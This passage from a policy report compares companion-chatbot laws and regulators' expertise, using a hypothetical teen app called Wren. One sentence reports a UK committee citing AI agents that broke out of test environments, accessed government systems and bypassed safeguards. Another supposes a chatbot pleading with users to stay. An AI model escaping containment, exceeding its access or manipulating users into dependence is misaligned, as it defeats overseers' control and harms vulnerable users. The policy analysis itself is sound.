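The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a European court would not have to decide whether software is a product or a service, as Judge Conway did in Garcia's case. Compensation covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. The girl who uses Wren could claim if she developed depression that a doctor diagnosed, but probably not if she were only lonely.

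She could sue the firm. She could also sue the model developer, as the maker of a component, if the model itself was defective and the firm had built it into Wren with the developer's consent. Neither company could avoid her claim by contract, though OpenAI's terms, which make product companies "solely responsible" for lawful use, might determine how the two companies divide the damages.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive helps in several ways:

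- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
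- If the science is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Behavioural evidence still matters a great deal under these rules. Someone has to show that depression is a typical result of using a clingy AI companion, and the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues found no such effect on the average adult. "Likely" is also a demanding standard. If the product raised the risk of a crisis by only a fifth, a claimant could hardly meet that standard with statistics alone.

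The disclosure rule has a gap too, because a company that never ran a test has no results to hand over. A separate law requiring the test would close this gap, because skipping the test would then break a safety rule and the court could presume the product was defective. The directive is therefore likely to work better in a country that also requires testing.

Companies can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Public research weakens this defence. For example, a company can hardly argue that emotional dependence was undiscoverable in 2027, because ImpactBench published 15 metrics for it in 2026.

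### What California asks companies to count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) puts duties on the operator, meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in the state. For Wren, the operator is the firm behind it, not the model developer or the school. The bill's definition of a companion chatbot covers any system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions for customer service, some video games and simple voice assistants. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could fall under it.

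Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish its details. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, and the office will publish the data.

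That referral count could easily mislead. Suppose two apps each have 1,000 users who express suicidal thoughts, and each of those users should get one referral. One app detects 90% of them and reports 900 referrals. The other detects 30% and reports 300, so the more dangerous app looks safer. False alarms would distort the figures further. The act requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not require operators to report error rates, or even how many users they have.

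According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments replaced the bill's third-party audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But an operator can comply with the act without testing whether its chatbot encourages delusions or makes teenagers dependent on it.

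New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, is similar but shorter. Operators must have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law does not require operators to test their products or publish reports.

### Utah's test against a therapist

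Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, applies to chatbots that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. It gives suppliers a legal defence if they write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. The policy must describe how the supplier involves licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot. It must also describe testing, before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would.

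This is a sensible way to encourage testing without forcing it on everyone, and it names a relevant profession and a comparison. But a supplier would find the comparison hard to make, because it would need figures for both the chatbot and the therapists, and studies like that of Draelos and colleagues graded only chatbots.

A trial also can't prove that one risk is no greater than another, because chance always leaves some uncertainty. Researchers instead choose a margin and test whether the new treatment is worse by more than that margin. Suppose 1% of patients get seriously worse during therapy, and the state would accept up to 1.5% for a chatbot.

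1. The margin is 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.005.
2. If the true rate is 1% in both groups, the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99/*n*, or 0.0198/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in each group.
3. For a 5% chance of wrongly passing a chatbot exactly at the limit, and an 80% chance of passing one that is as safe as therapy, the margin has to equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors.
4. So *n* = 2.487² × 0.0198/0.005², which is about 4,900 people in each group.

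If the state accepted up to 2%, about 1,200 people in each group would be enough. HB 452 does not specify a margin or a measure of risk, so two suppliers could file very different tests and both believe they had met the standard. The law also does not give the therapists a veto, so a supplier could overrule them, as OpenAI overruled its uneasy testers before the GPT-4o update.

### How California came to require child-safety audits

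In 2025 California's legislature also passed AB 1064, which would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI and the bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped it after child-safety and policy groups objected to the measure and to the attempt to bypass the legislature, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

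SB 1119 went through the ordinary legislative process, and Newsom signed it in September 2026 along with other child-safety laws described in CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* (2026). From 1 July 2027, an operator must document a comprehensive assessment of the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm the act covers. Operators must also submit to independent child-safety audits, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

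The official summaries of successive versions, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, show how much the bill changed:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Signed act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Ensure that the chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to minors | Removed |
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| Audit report | Goes to the attorney general within 90 days | The attorney general can obtain it "for cause" |
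| Public information | Yearly report by the attorney general on the audits | Removed; reports that the attorney general obtains are confidential |
| Lawsuits by children | Punitive damages available | For actual harm; no mention of punitive damages |

Linking the assessment to changes in the product was an improvement, because the GPT-4o update caused harm within days and a yearly assessment could have missed it. How much this helps depends on what counts as a substantial modification. One new line in the system prompt could make Wren plead with users to stay, and the firm might not consider the change substantial.

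The changes to reporting are harder to defend. If the attorney general needs a reason to ask for an audit report, the worst findings may stay in the company's files until a child has been harmed. Parents and schools will not be able to use the audits to compare companions. The act could have required a public summary while protecting trade secrets and children's data.

The auditors may also lack the necessary expertise. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the act would have required the attorney general to set standards for auditors' independence and eligibility, and procedures for the audits. The official summary of the signed act mentions no such rules. The threat of perjury should discourage auditors from lying about what they found, but it does not ensure that they can recognise a reply that would harm a child with an eating disorder.

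### China's rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025, and final measures took effect in July 2026. Under the draft, providers had to assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in if they found extreme distress or addiction. A human had to take over if a user talked explicitly about suicide. Providers also had to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and minors needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship.

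Providers also had to carry out a safety assessment when they launched such a service, and again when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and to send the result to the provincial regulator. These thresholds are far below the Digital Services Act's 45 million users, and a successful small firm like Wren's would probably reach them.

The draft came closer than any of the American laws to regulating emotional reliance itself. But it requires surveillance, because a company must analyse each user's most private conversations to measure her dependence, in a country where the state can demand much of what companies know. Measuring dependence this way is also unproven, since researchers still disagree about when closeness to an AI becomes harmful.

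The table compares these measures as they stood on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Who owes the duty | What must be tested | Who must be qualified | What is reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | Companies that supply or use the system | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | Nothing specified | In force since February 2025 |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Signatories with the most capable models | Large-scale harmful manipulation | Evaluators with knowledge of the risk | Report to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
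| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with 45 million EU users | Risks to minors and to mental well-being, yearly | Independent auditors with proven expertise | Reports to regulators and public versions | In force |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products and components, and some sellers | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | Evidence to a court, on a plausible claim | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
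| California SB 243 | Operator | Suicidal ideation, by evidence-based methods | Nobody specified | Crisis referrals and protocols, published | In force; reports from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Operator | Risks to minors, before release or major change | Independent auditor | Audit report to the attorney general, for cause | Signed September 2026; duties from July 2027 |
| Utah HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots that want the defence | Risk compared with human therapy | Licensed therapists | Policy filed with the state | In force since May 2025 |
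| New York companion law | Operator | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | Nothing specified | In force since November 2025 |
| China's measures (testing as in the draft) | Provider | Safety, at launch and at user thresholds | Nobody specified | Assessment to the provincial regulator | Final measures in force since July 2026 |

### A licence or a declaration

Britain has no law specifically for companion chatbots. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told a UK parliamentary committee that AI is regulated in the UK "but only incidentally and not well", and that rules on how companies develop it exist only in fields concerned with safety, such as medicine. In November 2026, The Observer asked whether companion chatbots should need a licence, like a medicine, or only the maker's own declaration, like a household appliance.

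A drug company must convince the regulator that a medicine is safe and works before anyone can sell it. The regulator employs people who can assess clinical trials, and monitoring continues after approval. A kettle manufacturer can usually start selling a kettle without outside approval, but it must check the kettle against safety requirements, keep a technical file and sign a declaration. Inspectors may ask for the file later.

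Self-declaration works for kettles because engineers agree on how hot a handle may get and how to measure it. There is no agreed limit or measure for emotional reliance, so the firm behind Wren could choose any test and declare its app safe for teenagers, and an inspector would have no standard for disputing the claim. The Department for Education's standards for schools come closest to one, but a firm can avoid them if pupils download its app themselves.

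A licence also gives less assurance of safety than it seems to. If a trial of *n* people finds no case of a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing no case would be about 5%. A trial of 3,000 people that found no cases would therefore be compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean up to 1,000 people harmed if a million used the product. Unlike a pill, a chatbot may also change overnight after approval, so the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new application. An urgent fix for a dangerous fault should not have to wait for one.

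In Britain, makers of most low-risk medical devices declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements, while riskier devices need an independent body's approval. The weakness of this system is that whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. An app that offers to treat depression may count, but one that offers friendship to depressed people probably doesn't. Utah's test of what a reasonable person would believe is better, and a rule for AI companions could go further by considering how people use them.

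Independent assessment before release is worth the delay for a product like Wren, which is designed to form relationships with children. For a recipe assistant, the company's own declaration of conformity could be enough. For products between these two, the company might declare conformity with a published test and release the product gradually, provided an outsider can check the results.

### What two parliamentary committees recommended

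In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not well placed to identify risks. The Committee holds that responsibility should lie with those best able to prevent the harm, which is much the same position as that of the economists who look for the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. In Wren's case, this would shift some responsibility from the school to the two companies.

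The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published its AI report on 14 September 2026 after taking evidence for more than a year. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee calls for an AI Bill with heavier obligations for riskier systems. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need prior approval, similar to a licence. Everyone in the supply chain would have to take due care, according to their role and the gravity of the risk, and a single statutory regulator could issue codes and punish violations. Regulators currently have no power to test AI systems before release.

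*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee wants to ban AI for "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". Banning emotional inference is reasonable for software that guesses an employee's mood from her face, but it could backfire for chatbots. A chatbot has to infer something about a user's emotions to notice that he is suicidal, and California, New York and China all require companies to respond to such signs. The committee proposes a public consultation on the exact list, which would be the place to make an exception for protecting users.

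The House of Commons committee on business and science published its report two months later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) is mostly about the most capable models, and its examples of recent trouble are AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It identifies ten gaps in British law. Several of them matter just as much for a companion app:

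- Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- The government has no statutory right of access to models.
- Nobody has to verify companies' safety claims independently, and companies do not have to provide evidence of safety before release.
- Companies do not have to report incidents, and the government cannot restrict or halt deployment.
- Victims lack adequate redress, and whistleblowers lack protection.

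The committee recommends action on each gap and says the country may need five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation. It insists that decisions about acceptable risk belong to a government accountable to Parliament. The AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

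Unlike California's laws on operators, the duty to prevent harm would apply to the developer behind Wren. On its own, it would leave the developer to guess what a court will consider adequate prevention. It would work better with the definitions of harm that the committee lists first. Both reports make recommendations that do not bind the government.

### Objections and replies

Small companies have the strongest complaint about cost, because much of the price of an audit does not depend on the number of users. A $200,000 audit costs $20 per user for an app with 10,000 users and two cents per user for one with 10 million. There may also be too few competent auditors, since the California analysis of SB 1119 cites an estimate of over 100 companion apps in active use worldwide, with new ones appearing constantly. Regulators could reduce the cost by publishing shared scenarios and accepting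 a developer's tests of the underlying model as part of the evidence, but they should not exempt a company just because it is small.

Companies also object to vague terms such as "significant harm", "unreasonable risk" and "substantially modified", which leave a cautious firm unsure what to do and let a reckless one interpret them generously. Exact limits in a statute would soon be out of date, and developers would train their models to stay just inside them. The human rights committee proposes putting broad principles in the statute and the details in codes of practice, which a regulator can update faster. The people who write the codes would then decide much of what the law requires in practice, so they need expertise in psychology as well as in law and software.

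An analysis for the California Senate acknowledges that the full effects of replacing human connection with AI are unknown. This gives opponents a better case for delaying fixed limits on use than for delaying a duty to test, because the tests would produce the missing evidence.

Free speech law may be the most serious legal obstacle to mandatory risk assessments in the United States. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required online companies to assess whether their services exposed children to harmful content. The court reasoned that the state was forcing companies to give opinions on controversial speech, and it blocked the requirement even though the assessments would be confidential. Companies could make the same argument against the risk assessments in SB 1119.

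The earlier law concerned material that other people had written, while SB 1119 concerns how a company designed its own product, and this difference may matter. A law is also safer if it requires a company to report facts, such as the share of simulated conversations in which the chatbot discouraged a teenager from seeing friends, than if it requires the company to judge what is good for children. Legislators would therefore do well to specify the measurements, which would also make the reports easier to compare.

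Some companies argue that they cannot disclose tests without revealing trade secrets. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), the barrister Louise Hooper warned members not to be "hoodwinked" by this argument. In her view, the public needs to know that a company is using AI, what it puts into the system, what it does with it, and that it tests the outputs properly. Courts and regulators already handle confidential material. Her reply is convincing for test results but weaker for test scenarios, because an oversight body may want to keep some of them secret.

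AB 1064 failed because of the objection about lost benefits. Newsom feared that it might keep minors off companion chatbots entirely, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*, a page on the website of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, replied that the bill targeted harmful uses and left the benefits for learning alone. But the bill's wording supported Newsom's fear, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm once in a million conversations is foreseeably capable of it, and no developer can promise that a language model will never fail. SB 1119 avoids this problem by requiring companies to assess the risk, not to guarantee that it is zero.

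Utah's HB 452 has a less obvious form of the same problem. It compares a chatbot with a licensed therapist, which is the right comparison for someone who could use either. But for someone who cannot see a therapist, the alternative is often no help at all, and a chatbot somewhat riskier than therapy might still leave them better off. To show this, a supplier would also have to compare its chatbot's users with people on a waiting list, and such a comparison does not count in its favour under the law.

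## Whether oversight bodies have the expertise to judge behavioural tests

Laws such as California's SB 1119 will lead companies to run many more tests, and someone has to judge whether they are any good. Suppose the firm behind Wren, the invented companion app, sends a regulator the results of a trial in which 150 teenagers used Wren for four weeks and another 150 did not. The firm reports no significant rise in loneliness.

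Few people working alone could spot all the possible problems with this trial. A statistician would point out that a trial this small has only about a 41% chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 standard deviations, so the result is weak evidence of safety. A developmental psychologist might object that the loneliness questionnaire was meant for adults, and ask whether any of the teenagers had stopped seeing friends. A specialist in human-computer interaction would check whether the trial version sent the same late-night notifications as the real app. A machine-learning engineer would ask whether the firm has changed the model since the trial, and a lawyer would ask whether the regulator can demand the raw data.

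### What the work requires

Before a regulator can judge any test, it has to specify the outcome that companies should avoid. Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), explained why this is difficult in an interview with The Record, *Behind the FTC's plan to hire child psychologists*. The harm is obvious when a fraud costs someone $90,000, but Bedoya said he was not expert enough to tell whether a child had a mental health harm, or the beginnings of one, or was just sad. Clinical psychologists can tell the difference, and developmental psychologists know how much time alone is normal for a fifteen-year-old. A lawyer then has to turn their answers into a rule that a court can apply.

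Running a behavioural test requires engineers to connect simulated users to the finished app, including its memory and notifications, and clinicians to grade the replies. Because clinicians often disagree about what is safe, an oversight body that runs tests needs several of them and someone who can analyse their disagreements.

Company data raise questions that no single profession can answer. In October 2025, *Letter from Sens Schiff and Padilla to FTC Chairman Ferguson* urged the FTC to ask chatbot companies about heavy users whom internal systems had flagged for self-harm and who then abruptly stopped using the service. This is a good question, but the answer would be easy to misread. Suppose 60 of 1,000 flagged users stop in a given month, compared with 5% of similar unflagged users. About 50 of the 1,000 would have stopped anyway, and chance alone typically moves that number by about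 seven, so the extra ten may mean nothing. Finding out what happened to the 60 would require contacting them or their families, which raises clinical and legal problems.

Finally, the regulator has to decide what to do when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose an update to Wren may be causing crises. Withdrawing it for a month would cost users and the firm $2 million, while leaving it in place would do $20 million of harm if the suspicion is correct. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the chance that the update is causing crises is above 10%. A regulator could therefore reasonably act on evidence that a scientist could reasonably call inconclusive.

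| Task | Skills needed | Best kept in-house | Can be called in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set an outcome | Clinical and developmental psychology, law | A psychologist and a lawyer | Specialists in particular conditions; users, parents and citizens |
| Judge a trial | Experimental design, statistics, psychology | A statistician who has run trials on people | Experts on a particular questionnaire or age group |
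| Run a test | Machine learning, human-computer interaction, clinical judgement | Engineers who can design and repeat the test | Clinicians to grade replies; universities to recruit participants |
| Read company data | Data science, statistics, psychology | Analysts with secure access | Privacy specialists |
| Decide under uncertainty | Law, statistics, economics | The officials who will answer for the decision | Advice only |

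An oversight body should employ people for work that comes up every week or involves confidential records. Rarer knowledge can come from outside, but the body needs to know enough about each field to choose outside experts and notice when they are wrong. For example, a regulator needs a psychologist who knows when to call a specialist in eating disorders, but it doesn't need to employ that specialist permanently.

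Even a modest programme would need a lot of staff. If a psychologist, a statistician and an engineer each spent four weeks a year on every app, reviewing 100 of the companion apps now in use would take 1,200 working weeks a year, or about 27 full-time specialists. If every app had a major update each quarter and each update needed a new four-week review, the programme would need about 109 specialists.

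Reviewing a random tenth of the apps would be much cheaper, but penalties would have to rise. In the earlier example, Wren's firm would run a required test only if it expected to lose more than $2.6 million by skipping it. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $26 million, close to everything the firm owns. It would therefore make sense to review apps for children every time and check lower-risk apps at random.

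### British regulators and the AI Security Institute

Britain has considerable expertise in how AI affects people, but most of it is outside the bodies that can punish companies. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), at least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch on AI, and much of their enforcement is reactive. Three of them gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026.

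Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, said it employed about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Ofcom also has behavioural scientists, who have run online experiments on the design of video platforms. But Breeze acknowledged that some new chatbot activities are not clearly covered by its online safety remit. Ofcom may therefore have the staff to assess Wren but lack the legal power to act on the results.

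The Equality and Human Rights Commission has a broad remit and little money. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut. This was originally the minimum the commission needed to perform its legal functions, and the commission has since taken on more functions. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, is gaining powers to require technical reports and compel witnesses. These powers could help it obtain Wren's test records if the case concerned personal data, but a data protection regulator is not obviously qualified to judge whether a fifteen-year-old is too attached to an app.

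The AI Security Institute, by contrast, has a budget of £66 million a year, almost four times the equality commission's. It has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before release. Its Human Influence team studies persuasion, sycophancy and relationships between people and AI, and runs large randomised trials. In a job advertisement, *Research Assistant* (2026), the institute asks for experience in planning experiments on people, strong statistics and coding, and knowledge of how developers train and evaluate models. Psychology is one of the fields it welcomes.

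The institute pays for this combination. A junior post has a base salary of £37,150 and a technical allowance of at least £27,850, which raises the salary by at least about three-quarters. A regulator limited to ordinary civil service pay would struggle to compete. Ofcom could learn a great deal about companions from the institute's trials, but the institute is not a regulator and cannot order a company to change its companion.

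The regulators told the committee that they would prefer a coordinating body to a single AI regulator, because each knows its own sector. Such a body could help them share specialists. For example, any of the thirteen regulators might need to borrow a developmental psychologist who understands language models, but they do not each need to employ one. The committee expressed a strong interest in a single regulator, which would make sharing easier but would take time to set up and would leave the same shortage of qualified people.

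### The EU's AI Office

The EU has put more of the legal power and technical knowledge in one body, its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and access to general-purpose models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

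The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández quotes a commissioner as saying that most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The safety and compliance units together have 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

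If the EU AI Office fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people, well below the 160 supervisory staff that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, which cites that recommendation, also warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Wren would also compete for attention with the office's other work. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities.

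The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows which skills the office thinks it lacks. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including social scientists and others who can design experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society, and experts on harmful manipulation. None of the ten descriptions mentions clinical or developmental psychology. The omission is understandable, because the code of practice for general-purpose AI concentrates on large-scale dangers, but it would leave the office poorly equipped to judge a claim about emotional reliance in children.

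The office put out a €9.08 million tender to buy some of the expertise it lacks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes one lot on harmful manipulation and another on "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot and will develop risk models and evaluations with its partners. Buying tests is sensible so long as someone in the office can tell whether they measure the right thing. The new staff start on one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total, so those who learn from one contractor's tests could leave before the office commissions the next ones.

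### Psychologists at the FTC

When Bedoya gave his interview in 2023, the FTC had 80 economists with doctorates, a dozen technologists and no full-time experts in psychology. He planned to hire a handful of psychologists by autumn 2024. The agency could already use consultants, but Bedoya wanted permanent in-house expertise on causation and damages.

The FTC planned to recruit researchers first because it needed people who could judge studies of whole populations, whereas clinicians treat individual children. This was a sound choice for a regulator that mostly reads evidence, but a body that also grades chatbot replies needs clinicians too. Communications Daily's *FTC Will Add Pediatricians to Staff for Kids’ Privacy Issues* (2024) reported that the plan had grown to include paediatricians.

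The plan depended heavily on the people promoting it, and President Trump dismissed one of them, Bedoya, in March 2025. That October, Schiff and Padilla were still urging the FTC to consider convening AI technologists and mental health experts for its work on chatbots.

By June 2026, the FTC had still not published the study of companion chatbots it began in September 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, made a good case for the study when he argued that lawmakers need empirical evidence because anecdotes and high-profile incidents dominate the debate (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*). *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency is also investigating these companies over risks to consumers. The FTC can therefore obtain evidence that few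 other bodies can, but the value of that evidence will depend on the expertise of the people who read it.

### A workshop of 13 people

These staffing figures match the impression of people who work with regulators. In *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) describe a British workshop. The 13 participants were five senior university researchers, four practitioners from regulators, and four people from think tanks, civil society and the private sector. They worked through scenarios in health, finance and education, then discussed how to study long relationships with AI and how to get the results into policy.

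Participants thought that many regulatory bodies involved few social scientists other than economists, which makes it hard to use qualitative evidence. Policymakers tend to trust quantitative results, and participants attributed the AI safety community's influence partly to its supply of benchmarks and specific proposals. A regulator that considers only numbers will probably miss some harms. For example, an interview is more likely than a record of a girl's hours on Wren to reveal why she prefers it to her friends.

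The participants also agreed that surveys, interviews and randomised trials are not enough to study these relationships, because most cover only a few hours or weeks. They proposed combining usage logs with diaries and with ethnography, in which a researcher observes people in their daily lives. Researchers could use these methods to learn how reliance develops and to help decide what a trial should measure. They would still need the trial, since a diary doesn't show what would have happened without the app.

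Another proposal was the living evidence review, a summary of research that its editors keep updating. Such a review would particularly help small regulators, because one team could read new trials for many agencies.

The workshop is thin evidence about the staffing of regulators because it did not count their staff. Nearly all the participants came from the UK or had links to it. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that the themes are their own interpretation of the notes. They attribute the low level of disagreement partly to the fact that most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory and few were building AI products. A product manager might have argued that some reliance is a sign of a useful tool. But the European and American job figures, which come from the agencies themselves, are consistent with the workshop's findings.

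### Regulators that run their own experiments

Some regulators already have the skills that AI oversight needs, though they use them on other products. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set up a Behavioural Hub in February 2019. *CMA Behavioural Hub*, a paper published by the OECD, lists 16 people who apply behavioural science there. They work alongside data scientists, engineers and digital forensics experts, and help case teams with quick advice, detailed evidence and experiments. Pi and colleagues cite the CMA's work on Apple and Google, in which experiments helped show how default settings shape users' choices.

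The arrangement works because the psychologists join a case while the lawyers are still deciding what to ask for. If the psychologists joined after the company had submitted its evidence, they could only criticise a test that someone else had designed. The CMA (2023) has also published principles on when and how it will run experiments, so a company can check whether the authority followed them.

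However, the CMA's usual questions are easier to answer than those about AI companions. An online experiment can show within minutes whether a default setting changes what people choose, whereas emotional reliance may take months to develop. A behavioural team could still test a protective feature, such as a break reminder or a less clingy goodbye message.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a similar tradition. Its *When and how we use field trials* (2018) includes an ethics procedure and a template for planning the analysis. In *Consumer policy is informed by human behaviour*, Nieboer adds that the FCA increasingly uses online experiments and that other regulators look to it for methods.

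The FCA's Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, is closer to what a chatbot regulator might need. It requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for customers and to monitor whether they do. A bank cannot defend itself just by pointing to a warning in the small print if its own data show that customers keep misunderstanding the product. Pi and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, with indicators for outcomes such as autonomy and psychological well-being.

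For Wren, an outcome rule would still work if the technology changed, because the firm would have to show that teenagers who use the app keep seeing their friends, whatever model it runs on. But the regulator would need more expertise to enforce it. An official can check a requirement for three-hourly reminders with a stopwatch, whereas checking an outcome means judging whether the firm's measurements and comparison group are sound and whether the users who dropped out skewed the results. Financial regulators can also compare a firm's figures with a long record of complaints and losses, but nobody yet has such a record for emotional reliance.

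### Field tests and advisory panels

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and does not regulate AI companies, has tried to build a shared test. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and the scenarios involved television spoilers, meal planning and an assistant called Pathfinder. Each application went through three levels of testing: model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make it fail) and field testing with ordinary users. Annotators marked the conversations, and the testers answered questionnaires.

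Using all three levels together is a good idea, because a fault that attackers can provoke may rarely occur in ordinary use. NIST planned field tests with several thousand people over repeated sessions, under test and control conditions. That design could detect moderate average effects that most companion trials would miss, but it would have too few participants to detect a rise in rare crises.

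The pilot was more a test of the method than of any serious harm. Revealing a plot twist is an ideal practice case because nobody suffers, but it offers little guidance on measuring dependence. NIST is still working on how to carry uncertainty through its scoring system and make statistical comparisons. Until that work is done, a regulator could not safely approve one app and reject another based on a small difference in scores.

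The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a model for bringing in outside expertise. Its staff review medical device applications and can put difficult questions to advisory committees. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA asked members to consider a hypothetical chatbot therapist for adults with depression, first on prescription and then in versions with wider use. They discussed what evidence it would need before approval and what its maker should monitor afterwards.

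A panel like this can decide what a good trial looks like before any company has a financial stake in the answer. The public can watch the meeting and comment, which makes it harder to hide disagreement among the experts. But a committee that meets for a day cannot read a company's logs or check each update, so it works better alongside permanent reviewers than in place of them. The FDA's remit also stops at medical devices, so the committee may never review a companion like Wren.

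### What existing audits have achieved

A regulator with few experts can require companies to hire outside auditors, and two such schemes have run long enough to judge. The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, most of them done by large accountancy firms, appeared in late 2024. Companies had a month to adopt a plan for acting on the auditors' recommendations or explain why they would not, and had to publish their response within three months of receiving the audit report. This created the first public record of these faults and of companies' promises to fix them.

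The audits were weaker on the psychological questions. The Act doesn't define an adequate assessment of risks to mental well-being, and in some cases auditors used definitions the company had supplied. Some also declined to reach conclusions about duties that the European Commission was already investigating, so the reports were least informative about the most serious concerns.

The Commission's investigation of TikTok went further. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications could harm users' well-being. Officials had examined the company's internal data, reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. This mix of skills is much closer to what a case about Wren would need. However, reaching that view took two years, which is long relative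 to a chatbot's lifespan.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an easier kind of test. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, which does not require a psychologist. If the tool selects 20% of the women and 40% of the men, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.5.

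Compliance has still been poor, or at least impossible to confirm. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, so an outsider cannot tell whether the other employers broke it or decided that it did not apply to them.

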